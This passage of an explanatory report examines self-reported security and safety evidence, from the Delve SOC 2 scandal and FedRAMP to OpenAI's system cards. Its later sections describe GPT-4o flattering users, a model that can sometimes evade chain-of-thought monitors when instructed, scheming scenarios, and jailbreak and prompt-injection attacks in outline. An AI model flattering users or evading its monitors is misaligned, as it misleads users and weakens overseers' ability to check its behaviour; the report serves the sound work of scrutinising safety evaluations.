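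Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several customers, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, had announced they were moving to rival platforms. Delve responded by offering customers formal engagement letters from their auditors, moving its conversations with auditors into channels that customers could read, and labelling its templates more clearly. The changes are sensible, but they would not show whether the auditors had done the earlier tests.

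The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it doesn't name. It can act against its own members and refer unlicensed firms to state regulators. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a weaker source, mentions a class action. No public authority appears to have announced a finding against Delve or its auditors by early December 2026.

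The AICPA has also changed how accountants check one another's work. Firms must have a peer review only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May, the AICPA advised reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's examinations look suspiciously quick, reviewers may take about five from different partners and compare them. Examinations with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests fail to meet professional standards if nobody designed them around the client's risks, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Comparing several files is a good way to catch copied reports, because a reviewer who sees only one may not notice the copying.

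### Why few customers read the reports

A single customer couldn't have noticed that hundreds of companies had the same test results, but could have seen that the result for cyber insurance didn't match the control. Few people seem to have read that far. Corporate Compliance Insights describes buyers who demand a SOC 2 report, receive it and move on. DeepDelver also found that quite a few large companies "just tick some internal box".

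The buyer's employees have little reason to do more. Their own auditor will ask whether they have a report from every supplier, and a bad report satisfies that request as well as a good one. Reading a report takes hours and may delay a purchase that their colleagues want. McKenzie notes that purchasing software can request the report automatically, so often no person decides to ask for it. But if a supplier later loses the data, the companies that relied on the report may be legally liable, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

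The supplier has even less reason to want a demanding examination. DeepDelver's company bargained Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000, which also covered a second certification and 200 hours of penetration testing. McKenzie estimates that the testing alone would normally cost tens of thousands of dollars. The company spent about four hours, plus two per employee, following Delve's process, and later spent more than 200 hours doing the work properly. If buyers treat both results alike, the supplier gains nothing from the extra hours.

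Asking for one underlying document was a better test than the whole SOC 2 report. Some buyers asked DeepDelver's company for its penetration test report and latest risk assessment. The company could not honestly provide them, and it lost several deals.

### A control that is on but does not protect the data

The report can mislead even if the software fabricates no evidence, every integration works and the accountant is independent. This is because it is much easier for software to check that a control is switched on than that it achieves its purpose.

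Disk encryption, for example, scrambles the data on a laptop so that nobody can read it without the password, and a program can easily confirm every day that it is on. A company could truthfully report that it encrypts 100% of its laptops, but that percentage covers only the laptops the software monitors. An employee may have copied customer data to a personal computer that isn't on the list. Encryption also doesn't protect the data from someone who has the password, such as an employee who resigns and keeps the laptop.

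That is why McKenzie describes encryption as one of several layers. The company should also recover the laptop, close the employee's accounts within hours and record which files the employee downloaded. Software can check some of this, but somebody first has to think of the departing employee and ask whether the layers work together.

An AI developer could just as truthfully report that a filter for dangerous requests was switched on for 100% of conversations. To show whether the filter protects anyone, a tester would have to try to get past it and publish how often they succeeded.

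## US government suppliers: self-attestation forms, checked scores and continuous monitoring

A start-up's customers have little power over it, and few of them read its SOC 2 report. The US government has more power over its suppliers because it buys enough to set the terms and can sue those that lie to it. Even so, it has often accepted suppliers' own statements about their security, including signed forms, self-calculated scores and, most recently, weekly results from their own software.

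### What software companies signed

In 2020 Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds and stole data. After the attack, the government wanted a standard way to judge its software suppliers, according to *Software De-Simplified*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-22-18. The memo barred agencies from using most new or newly updated commercial software until the producer had attested that it followed certain secure development practices.

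The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote the form and published the full text in *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024). The signatory declared that "to the best of my knowledge" the company consistently followed four groups of practices.

| Subject | What the company declared | Room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Development systems | It separates and monitors them, controls logins and encrypts sensitive data | Encryption only "to the extent practicable and based on risk" |
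| Code and components | It uses automated tools or similar processes to keep them trustworthy | A "good-faith effort" is enough |
| Origin of the code | It keeps records of where code and components came from | "To the greatest extent feasible" |
| Vulnerabilities | It checks for them before each release and accepts reports from outsiders | It needs a policy for dealing with flaws before release, but the form doesn't ask whether any remain |

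The company attached no evidence. CISA estimated that the whole task, including gathering information, would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. A company could submit an outside assessor's report instead of a signature, but the agency then had to keep the report off the public web.

One signature also covered all later versions of the product until the company told agencies that its practices had changed, whereas a weekly automated report at least carries a new date each time. Because the statement concerned the company's practices and what the signatory knew about them, a chief executive could have signed it honestly while undiscovered intruders were inside the company's network.

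A company that couldn't attest to a practice on the form could say so, describe what it did instead and submit a plan for improvement. The agency could then keep using the software if OMB granted an extension or waiver. But this meant extra work and a risk of losing the sale, both of which a company could avoid by signing falsely, unless it was caught.

Early drafts of the form required the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign it. After an industry coalition objected to the burden, CISA let companies have another employee sign if that person had authority to bind the company, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*.

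### Why OMB withdrew the requirement

OMB's director, Russell Vought, cancelled M-22-18 on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the policy's processes "unproven and burdensome" and said they "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also objected that the policy kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and that it ignored insecure hardware. Each agency must now decide how to check its suppliers.

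"Unproven" is fair, since a form without evidence could hardly show whether the software was safer. But the memorandum gives no figures for the burden or the benefit, and a few hours of paperwork is very little compared with a Common Criteria evaluation, though changing how a company develops software can take far more work. The point about hardware is a reason to extend the policy rather than cancel it.

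The form's defenders value a single standard. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) warns that an ad hoc approach will probably create more uncertainty for companies selling to the government. SC Media's *The Trump administration’s recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* finds it odd that OMB still endorses the form as an option after condemning the policy behind it. The common form also gave the government a written promise from every supplier and warned that a wilful lie could be a crime.

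Vought's alternative is for agencies to validate their suppliers' security themselves. This would be better than a signed form if agencies had the staff to do it, but the history of FedRAMP shows that many don't.

### Georgia Tech and the score of 98

Defence contractors have had to report a score for how well they meet the security requirements in NIST's publication SP 800-171, which apply to contractors' systems that hold sensitive defence information. Defence contracts have included these requirements since 2017. A contractor scores 110 if it meets all of them and loses points for each one it doesn't meet. The government said that submitting a score was a condition of award for the contracts in the Georgia Tech case.

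In December 2020 the Georgia Institute of Technology and its contracting arm reported a score of 98 for the whole campus. According to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the government considered this false because Georgia Tech had no campus-wide computer system and the score described a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment rather than any system that would hold the defence information.

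The government also alleged that the Astrolavos Lab, which did sensitive cyber-defence research for the Defense Department, had no antivirus software on its computers and networks until December 2021 and no written security plan until at least February 2020. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the government quoted a 2019 email calling antivirus software on individual machines "a nonstarter".

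Two members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team, Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, sued in 2022, and the government joined the case in 2024. Georgia Tech asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the security rules didn't apply to its contracts. Georgia Tech settled in September 2025 for $875,000 without admitting liability, and no court decided whether the allegations were true. It said in a statement that the government had "mischaracterized our commitment to cybersecurity" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations*, 2025).

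If the government was right, the system that scored 98 did not exist, and almost any outside check would have revealed that. The Defense Department has since introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires outside assessments for many contractors with sensitive information and lets others assess themselves. An outside assessor can still miss flaws, as the Common Criteria laboratories did, but would at least have to look at a real network.

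### What liability adds to a self-report

Craig and Koza sued under the False Claims Act, which applies to false claims for government money. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of what it recovers, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology*. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's losses, plus penalties. Craig and Koza received $201,250, or 23% of the settlement.

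The Act makes a self-report more credible if lying is likely to cost more than it gains. The two contracts in this case were worth about $31.2 million, so Georgia Tech could have owed more than $90 million, according to Mondaq's *Georgia Tech Settles Cybersecurity Whistleblower Suit for $875K*. Suppose a company would earn a 10% profit on contracts of that size and could win them only with a false score:

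gain from lying = 10% × $31.2 million = $3.12 million

cost if caught = 3 × $31.2 million = $93.6 million

Lying would then lose the company money on average if the chance of having to pay was more than about one in 30. But if the company expected to settle for $875,000, it would profit from lying even if the government caught it every time, leaving aside legal fees and lost future business.

Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) notes that the Georgia Tech settlement was well below expectations and smaller than earlier ones, including Pennsylvania State University's $1.25 million settlement. The dispute over whether the rules applied may have weakened the government's case.

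Liability also works only when a statement is specific enough to be proved false. A score of 98 for a particular system is specific enough, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had not made a "good-faith effort" to protect its code. ACME's report counted only *detected* leaks, so it would be true no matter how many leaks the detector missed, and the threat of a lawsuit would give ACME no reason to buy a better detector.

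Somebody must also discover the lie. Here two insiders did, with a financial reward for coming forward. Automation could help investigators if the company had to keep its test code and settings, which would show what it chose to measure and when that changed. But a false safety report on an AI developer's public website would not by itself be a claim for government money, so the Act would matter mainly when the developer sold to the government. Penalties for misleading the general public have to come from other laws, such as California's AI transparency law.

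Liability still matters when outsiders assess suppliers, because suppliers can deceive assessors too. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee, alleging that she hid defects in a cloud platform from the company's outside assessors and told colleagues to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself, according to the news organisation ProPublica.

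### What FedRAMP's reviews were like before

The Accenture platform was subject to FedRAMP, whose approval lets many agencies use a cloud service after a single assessment. FedRAMP's traditional process relies on long written descriptions of a service's security. The cloud company chooses and pays an outside firm to assess the service. An agency may review it too, and FedRAMP's staff then examine the package.

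ProPublica used internal records and interviews to reconstruct the review of Microsoft's GCC High, a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved the product for its own use in early 2020. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. They suggested starting with just the email service, but never received the detail they wanted even for that.

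A former reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, two assessment firms that Microsoft had hired, told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get the full picture either. FedRAMP had encouraged such confidential warnings because firms might not want to criticise a client in an official report. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully examine. But an official report is much less useful if reviewers have to ask the assessor privately what it thinks.

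FedRAMP ended its review of GCC High in October 2023, after 480 hours and 18 technical sessions. A new team reopened the review in 2024, finished reviewing only two of the product's many services, and found problems with fundamentals such as scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, with a warning to agencies, largely because so many of them were already using it.

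Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and never received the team's critical findings. Its representative John Bergin blamed the delay on the lack of any standard for the diagrams. The lack of a standard may have made the work harder, but reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail. It also doesn't explain why FedRAMP approved a product that its own team felt unable to judge.

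### One indicator under FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP announced a replacement for its old review method, called 20x, in March 2025. FedRAMP (2025) described the old method as "onerous paperwork-based traditional review" and said it had designed 20x for automation. Instead of writing long descriptions, providers show that they meet a set of short requirements, called Key Security Indicators, and supply the results in a machine-readable format.

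One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires users to log in without a password where feasible, for example with a security key. Otherwise they need a strong password and a second proof of identity that a fake login page cannot capture. This requirement relates to 17 controls in the older rules.

FedRAMP lets the provider choose how to check. A program could list the accounts in the company's login system and check which login methods each one allows. An account would pass if it allowed only passwordless logins, or if it required both a strong password and a suitable second proof of identity. If any account allowed a password alone, the indicator would fail, and the program would record the date and the result.

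The pilot's rules, in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, required providers to repeat checks of computer systems at least every seven days and to check other things, such as staff procedures, every three months.

This is a good use of automation because the question has a definite answer for each account. The words "where feasible" don't weaken the requirement much, since both alternatives are secure. The buyer also wrote this requirement, whereas ACME wrote its own. But as with encrypted laptops, the program checks only what is on the list, so it would miss an old administrator account outside the central login system.

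Many other indicators are less suited to automated checking. One requires the provider to keep reviewing its logs, and another requires it to review and demonstrate executives' support for security. Software can record that a review took place, but not whether the reviewers understood what they saw. Target's staff, for example, received urgent alerts and did not act on them.

### The assessors' remaining job

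Outside assessors must still review all the indicators once a year for Classes B, C and D, which correspond roughly to the old low, moderate and high levels. Between these annual reviews, the provider's own software checks the indicators. For the new entry-level Class A, FedRAMP's assessment is optional, and providers rely on another security framework instead.

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tells assessors to examine the protections, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. It also separates two questions that compliance software often merges. For a firewall, for example, the provider must show that the blocking rules are in place and, separately, that the firewall blocks traffic.

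During the second pilot, FedRAMP also wanted assessors to find out whether each automated check would fail when it should, and whether anyone had tested this. This is probably the most useful question an assessor could ask about any automated attestation. For the login indicator, the assessor could create an account protected only by a password and see whether the next report showed a failure. The result would be direct evidence of how easily an insecure system can pass.

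The pilot's rules for assessors were weaker. According to FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment*, assessors could judge companies they had advised within the previous two years, and could use tools they had developed themselves. FedRAMP described the assessor as "a helping hand" and did not want assessors' opinions on the provider's security decisions or on whether to approve the service. Some flexibility was reasonable while everybody was learning a new method, but it made the assessments less independent when FedRAMP most needed to know whether the method worked.

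In its review of the pilot, FedRAMP (2026) acknowledged that assessors valued the collaboration but were unsure how deeply to test. In the programme's own opinion, the new approach has freed security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance". The review reports submissions, approvals and lessons about the process, but doesn't compare the security of the pilot's services with that of services approved the old way.

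### From pilot to full programme

FedRAMP opened 20x to all cloud providers in stages from August 2026, after two pilots.

| Stage | Dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot | April to September 2025 | 26 complete submissions, of which FedRAMP finished reviewing 13 |
| Second pilot | November 2025 to March 2026 | 14 qualifying submissions; a first group approved on 6 March and six more providers by 27 April |
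| Full programme | From August 2026 | Seven Class A certifications and one Class C by 3 November; nearly 100 products in progress |

The first-pilot figures come from FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the Class C certification went to the AI company Perplexity and that Anthropic is among the companies with products in progress. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a Class C certification from the pilot. Since 21 October, FedRAMP's public list of products has distinguished pilot certifications from full ones (FedRAMP, 2026), which is useful because the pilot's rules were much looser.

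FedRAMP will accept new applications under the old process until June 2027 and plans to retire existing approvals by the end of 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*.

Critics worry more about who will examine the results than about the indicators themselves. FedRAMP has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. People who have worked there told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, replied that oversight is now stronger. But it also said that FedRAMP's role is only to ensure that agencies have the information to decide for themselves whether a service is secure enough. Agencies often lack the staff to make that decision.

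Automation could ease this shortage. An agency's software could compare hundreds of providers and flag the few whose results had worsened, which nobody could do with hundreds of long documents. But automation would not have settled the dispute over GCC High, where reviewers needed a company to explain a complicated system and needed the authority to refuse approval when it didn't. FedRAMP says agencies already use pilot-certified products widely, so it could again find it hard to withdraw approval from a service the government depends on.

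### A test that the buyer runs itself

In 2025 FedRAMP sent an emergency security notice to its approved cloud providers and found that many had not kept their contact details up to date. It therefore made a working security inbox a condition of approval from January 2026 and began testing the inboxes every quarter.

On 9 March FedRAMP wrote to all 635 listed services. Its *Testing Readiness* (2026) reports that 80% replied and that 93% of those met the deadline, so only about three-quarters of all the services answered on time. The message also asked whether providers had met a separate requirement to publish guidance on secure settings, and 91% of those that replied said yes. The 91% is much weaker evidence because FedRAMP tested whether services replied on time but only asked whether they had published the guidance.

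By the July test, services that failed risked losing their approval. This time 652 services (99%) replied. FedRAMP (2026) publicly named the ten that didn't, including products from Accenture Federal Services and CGI Federal, and gave them until 4 August to submit a plan to fix the problem.

The threat probably contributed to the improvement, though providers had also had six months to get used to the rule. FedRAMP sent up to four reminders and contacted some providers' customers, so a reply in July didn't prove that a provider would respond within hours in a real emergency. It also announced the March test almost three weeks in advance. An unannounced message with no reminders would be a harder test and would cost FedRAMP no more to send.

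## OpenAI's published safety evaluations: what the reports show and how they change

FedRAMP wrote the question for its inbox test and counted the replies itself. OpenAI, by contrast, runs most of its own safety tests and decides which results to publish, a limitation Engadget pointed out in *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025). But OpenAI has published enough results to show what happens when a developer repeatedly reports on its own models.

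### From the hub to the deployment safety site

OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a public web page of test results, on 14 May 2025. The company already published results in system cards, reports on a model's safety tests and safeguards that are usually issued at release. The hub was meant to add results "on an ongoing basis", through periodic updates. It covered four kinds of test: requests for disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), factual errors, and conflicts between instructions from different sources. OpenAI described the results as a snapshot from a subset of its tests.

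It is hard to establish how often OpenAI updated the hub, because there seems to be no public count of the updates and the launch page had only a "last updated" date, which doesn't show earlier revisions. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, an outsider's tutorial, lists several tests that were not on the page at launch, so there was at least one update. OpenAI could hardly break a promise to update the page "periodically", whereas a cloud provider in FedRAMP's pilot would have broken a clear rule if it had let eight days pass between checks.

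OpenAI now publishes its system cards on a site called *Deployment safety*. Recent entries include a 29 October 2026 update to the GPT-6 Luna card and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. New reports appear often because OpenAI releases models often. But ETSI's method also calls for a new assessment on a schedule or when something looks wrong. If users find a new way around an existing model's safeguards, reports tied to releases may not reflect it until the next release.

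Readers also need to know which model a report describes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, ChatGPT subscribers received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, still had the previous one. Both had the same name, so OpenAI labeled them "July" and "August" in the report. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of nine AI providers, found that seven publish numerical safety results, but no public mechanism ties those results to the version customers are using. A published cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model would help, but customers would also need proof that the company was running that model.

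### How a prompt becomes a percentage

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, published on 5 March 2026, gives the results of a harassment test. The test uses conversations based on difficult examples from real use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers, writes the next reply in each conversation. An autograder, a program that replaces a human grader, then checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's harassment policy. The published score is the share of replies that comply with the policy.

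GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.790, so the autograder flagged 21% of its replies. Ordinary users would see far fewer violations, because OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models had handled badly.

A model could get a perfect score on this test by refusing every request, so the hub had a second measure that checked whether a model complied with harmless requests.

The score also depends on the autograder. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and found that the score was low because the autograder had wrongly marked translations of text containing disallowed material as violations. OpenAI's policy allows such translations. Autograder mistakes that make a model look safer are harder to discover, because a developer has less reason to investigate a good score.

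### What 99.9534% means

The GPT-5.4 card contains a second harassment figure, which looks much better. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate the harassment policy.

To make this estimate, OpenAI took conversations that people had held with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and removed identifying details. It chose conversations broadly representative of recent use, not especially difficult ones. GPT-5.4 Thinking then wrote a new version of the last reply in each conversation, and software labelled the results. OpenAI extrapolated from these labels to the share of all outputs that would violate the policy:

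100% − 99.9534% = 0.0466%, or about one output in 2,146

The card doesn't give the number of outputs that users receive. If it were 100 million a day, about 46,600 of them would violate the harassment policy. OpenAI expects the real number to be lower because the estimate leaves out its other safeguards. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the estimated share of outputs that didn't violate the policy was 99.9441%, which would mean 55,900 violations a day at the same volume. The newer model's estimated violation rate is 17% lower, though the two models' percentages of non-violating outputs are almost identical.

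OpenAI has tested this method, which it calls *Deployment Simulation*, against real usage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the tests covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see how the released model behaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, reports that when a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Tests built from difficult prompts did little better than chance, at 54%.

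OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in 8 of 11 cases with large changes, simulation came closer than the simpler method of assuming the old rate would continue. That is encouraging, but 11 cases are not many.

These results support using the method to warn of large changes, which OpenAI says is its main use for the estimates. The results don't justify reporting the estimates to four decimal places. The estimated harassment rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differ by a factor of only 1.2, which is smaller than the changes in the accuracy figures above.

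In the GPT-5.5 card, seven weeks later, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the new model's replies might violate the harassment policy, roughly the same as for GPT-5.2. The earlier improvement had apparently disappeared. Harassment may have become more common, or the change may come from the more recent conversations used for this estimate or from errors in the method, which OpenAI warned has "sometimes significant biases". The card did present the result more clearly by reporting the share of bad replies rather than good ones, since 0.056% is easier to grasp than 99.944%.

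OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally can't see the data needed to repeat the calculation, because users' conversations are private. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the conversations, but doing so makes the most realistic estimates among the hardest to check.

### Why scores from different cards are hard to compare

OpenAI has replaced or dropped many of the tests in its system cards, so comparing the cards in order may not show whether its models are becoming safer.

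| Test | What OpenAI did | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests of disallowed content | Introduced harder tests, called Production Benchmarks | Models had nearly saturated the old ones |
| Jailbreaks based on StrongReject, an academic benchmark | Replaced them with attacks that adapt during a conversation | The new test is harder and more realistic |
| Prompt injection through connected services and software functions | Retired the tests by September 2026 | Recent models had saturated them |
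| Two tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour | Dropped them in April 2026 until it can improve them | The grading was unreliable |

These are good reasons. A test is saturated when nearly every model passes it, so its results no longer distinguish between them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop AI safety benchmarks, found that the field has no established norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark, so each developer decides for itself.

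OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* card describes the old jailbreak test, StrongReject, as inserting a known trick into a forbidden request. In the new test, the attacker can respond to the model's answers and change tactics. OpenAI ran GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the new test, so readers can compare those three models' scores with one another but not with the StrongReject scores from 2025.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email. GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted 99.8% of the attacks through connected services, up from 78.1% for GPT-5.1. But OpenAI disclosed that the test came from "splits of the data we used for training", so the result does not show how well the model would resist new attacks. Without this one-sentence disclosure in the card, most readers would have misread the improvement. On the companion test of software functions, the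 score fell from 100% to 97.8%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addresses this problem more directly in its tests of known jailbreaks. Half of the prompts came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI also had an outside company, Gray Swan, test the model's resistance to prompt injection.

Even the new tests may not last long. OpenAI introduced its current prompt injection tests with GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra already resists 99.79% of the hidden instructions, up from 96.23%. That still leaves an opening for a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded would be

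1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 88%

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one attack will probably resist similar ones. OpenAI's newer jailbreak test measures persistence directly by passing a model only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget.

Scores can change even when a test's name stays the same. The GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards both include results for GPT-5.2 Thinking on the Production Benchmarks.

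| Category | GPT-5.2 in the March card | GPT-5.2 in the April card | GPT-5.4 in both cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.923 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Hate | 0.979 | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.991 | 0.948 | 0.966 |
| Harassment | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.790 |

In March, GPT-5.4 appeared worse than GPT-5.2 on hate and on sexual content involving minors. In April it appeared better, although its scores hadn't changed. OpenAI had also described GPT-5.4's improvement on non-violent wrongdoing as statistically significant, but most of it disappeared when GPT-5.2's score rose.

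OpenAI says that results for older models come from their latest versions and "may vary slightly" from those it published earlier. But the failure rate in the first row fell from 7.7% to 0.7%, a much larger change than "slightly" suggests. Either GPT-5.2 or the measurement had changed considerably, and the cards don't show which. By September, OpenAI was warning more plainly that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones.

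OpenAI could keep running a retired test alongside its replacement for several releases. Old tests cost little to run, and a test that every earlier model passed can still show that a new one has got worse. For example, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored a perfect 1.000 on extremism, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.925. OpenAI says that most of GPT-5.5's declines were not statistically significant, so this one may be noise, but it is worth checking.

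### Two monitoring tests and a reversed finding

The two tests that OpenAI dropped in April measured something different from bad replies. Models such as GPT-5.4 Thinking write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read this reasoning and look for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI scores how well such monitoring works by combining two rates:

score = share of misbehaviour the monitor flags × share of acceptable behaviour it leaves alone

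A monitor that flagged everything would therefore score zero.

In March, OpenAI reported that monitoring had "improved substantially" and was close to 100% in a group of tests called agentic misalignment, which includes scenarios where a model could scheme or commit sabotage. On 24 April it revised that section of the card, which now lists agentic misalignment and Memory as the two groups with "substantial regressions". Memory had already looked worse in March. The revision also changed the reported result for a group of tests with impossible tasks from a decline to an improvement.

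The revised section gives the date of the update but doesn't mention that these findings were reversed. It describes a new way of reducing noise in some of the results, without explaining whether this caused the reversal. Someone who read the card in March would have to compare the two versions to notice the change.

OpenAI examined individual cases by hand to find out why the scores had fallen. In the Memory test, the model received a hint, and its reasoning often showed that it was using the hint. The monitor correctly flagged this, but the test counted the flag as a false alarm because the autograder had graded the hint as not affecting the final answer. In the Anti-Scheming test, the monitor checked for suspicious behaviour in general, while the grader checked for only one kind. OpenAI concluded that the tests were probably at fault, though it couldn't fully rule out other explanations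 for the Memory result.

This account is plausible, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. But OpenAI scrutinised these tests more closely after its model had done badly on them, and similar scrutiny of the other tests might have found errors in the model's favour. Still, OpenAI told readers which tests it was removing and what the results had been, whereas vendors under Common Criteria could quietly withdraw a flawed feature from the evaluation.

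In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reported that the model was about as easy to monitor as others in the series. The average behind that claim excludes both tests, so it can't show whether the apparent problems persisted. However, OpenAI has disclosed bad news about monitoring. Near the top of the GPT-6 Astra card, it reports that monitoring works less well than it did for the previous model, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to.

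### GPT-6 Astra's change log

OpenAI has handled later corrections better. The GPT-6 Astra card, published on 3 September 2026, begins with a log of changes to the report.

- On 9 September OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. It also removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers.
- On 22 September it corrected the scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. It also noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.
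- On 29 September it added information about a new product that uses the model.

A log like this lets readers see that a report has changed and decide whether the change matters. The incorrect HealthBench scores had been public for 19 days, but many errors in published reports never become known. The log would be more useful if its entries gave the old and new scores, since readers can't tell from "revised the values" whether the error was trivial.

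Weekly reports would need the same kind of log, because the software would repeat a misconfigured test until somebody noticed.

### GPT-4o: a problem that the tests missed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, a serious problem that OpenAI's tests had not yet caught. *Safety evaluations hub*, a presentation at Seoul National University (이, 2025), says some users reported that the model praised them even when they described killing animals. OpenAI acknowledged the problem on 28 April and withdrew the update, as *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* also reports.

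In a longer explanation published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update's results had generally looked good in offline tests, which a developer runs without live users. The hub opened twelve days later with four subjects, and sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, was not among them. A model can do well on tests of hateful content and jailbreaks while telling users whatever they want to hear. Even if the hub had existed in April and OpenAI had updated it every day, its scores would probably have given no warning.

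OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* explains that measurements of live conversations show how common a problem is and how users' behaviour is changing, whereas the company's offline tests concentrate on conversations close to the worst case. Replaying real conversations before release might have exposed the flattery, because it affected everyday use, but only if the labelling software had looked for it.

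### Whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed its own card

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but the system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; "SOTA" means "state of the art"), Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research, and said they could find no public safety tests of it.

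They had noticed the gap by accident. They ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost $6,000, and the score was surprisingly high. When they looked for OpenAI's own results for comparison, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either.

After readers responded, the authors corrected their post to say that the practice went back at least to an earlier model, o3-pro, and that Pro was probably not a separate model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* had already described GPT-5 Pro as the ordinary thinking model with a setting that does more computation in parallel. OpenAI therefore treated the ordinary model's results as "strong proxies" for Pro's and didn't repeat most of the tests. It did repeat the biology tests, because the ordinary model was already close to the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards.

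OpenAI's position is reasonable for many tests of behaviour. If a model almost always refuses to help with a crime, running it several times and selecting one answer will probably produce a refusal too. It is much weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem on 10% of its attempts, and Pro makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a correct one:

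1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

The underlying model is the same, but the system that customers use is almost six times as likely to solve the problem. In practice, attempts overlap and selection is imperfect, so the gain will usually be smaller. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, wrote about o3-pro that a *system* card should cover more than the model, and that if OpenAI had decided a full assessment was not worth the time, it should have said so.

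Mahajan and a co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because of OpenAI's other safeguards. They also couldn't know whether OpenAI had tested the model privately. They objected that outsiders had no results to judge.

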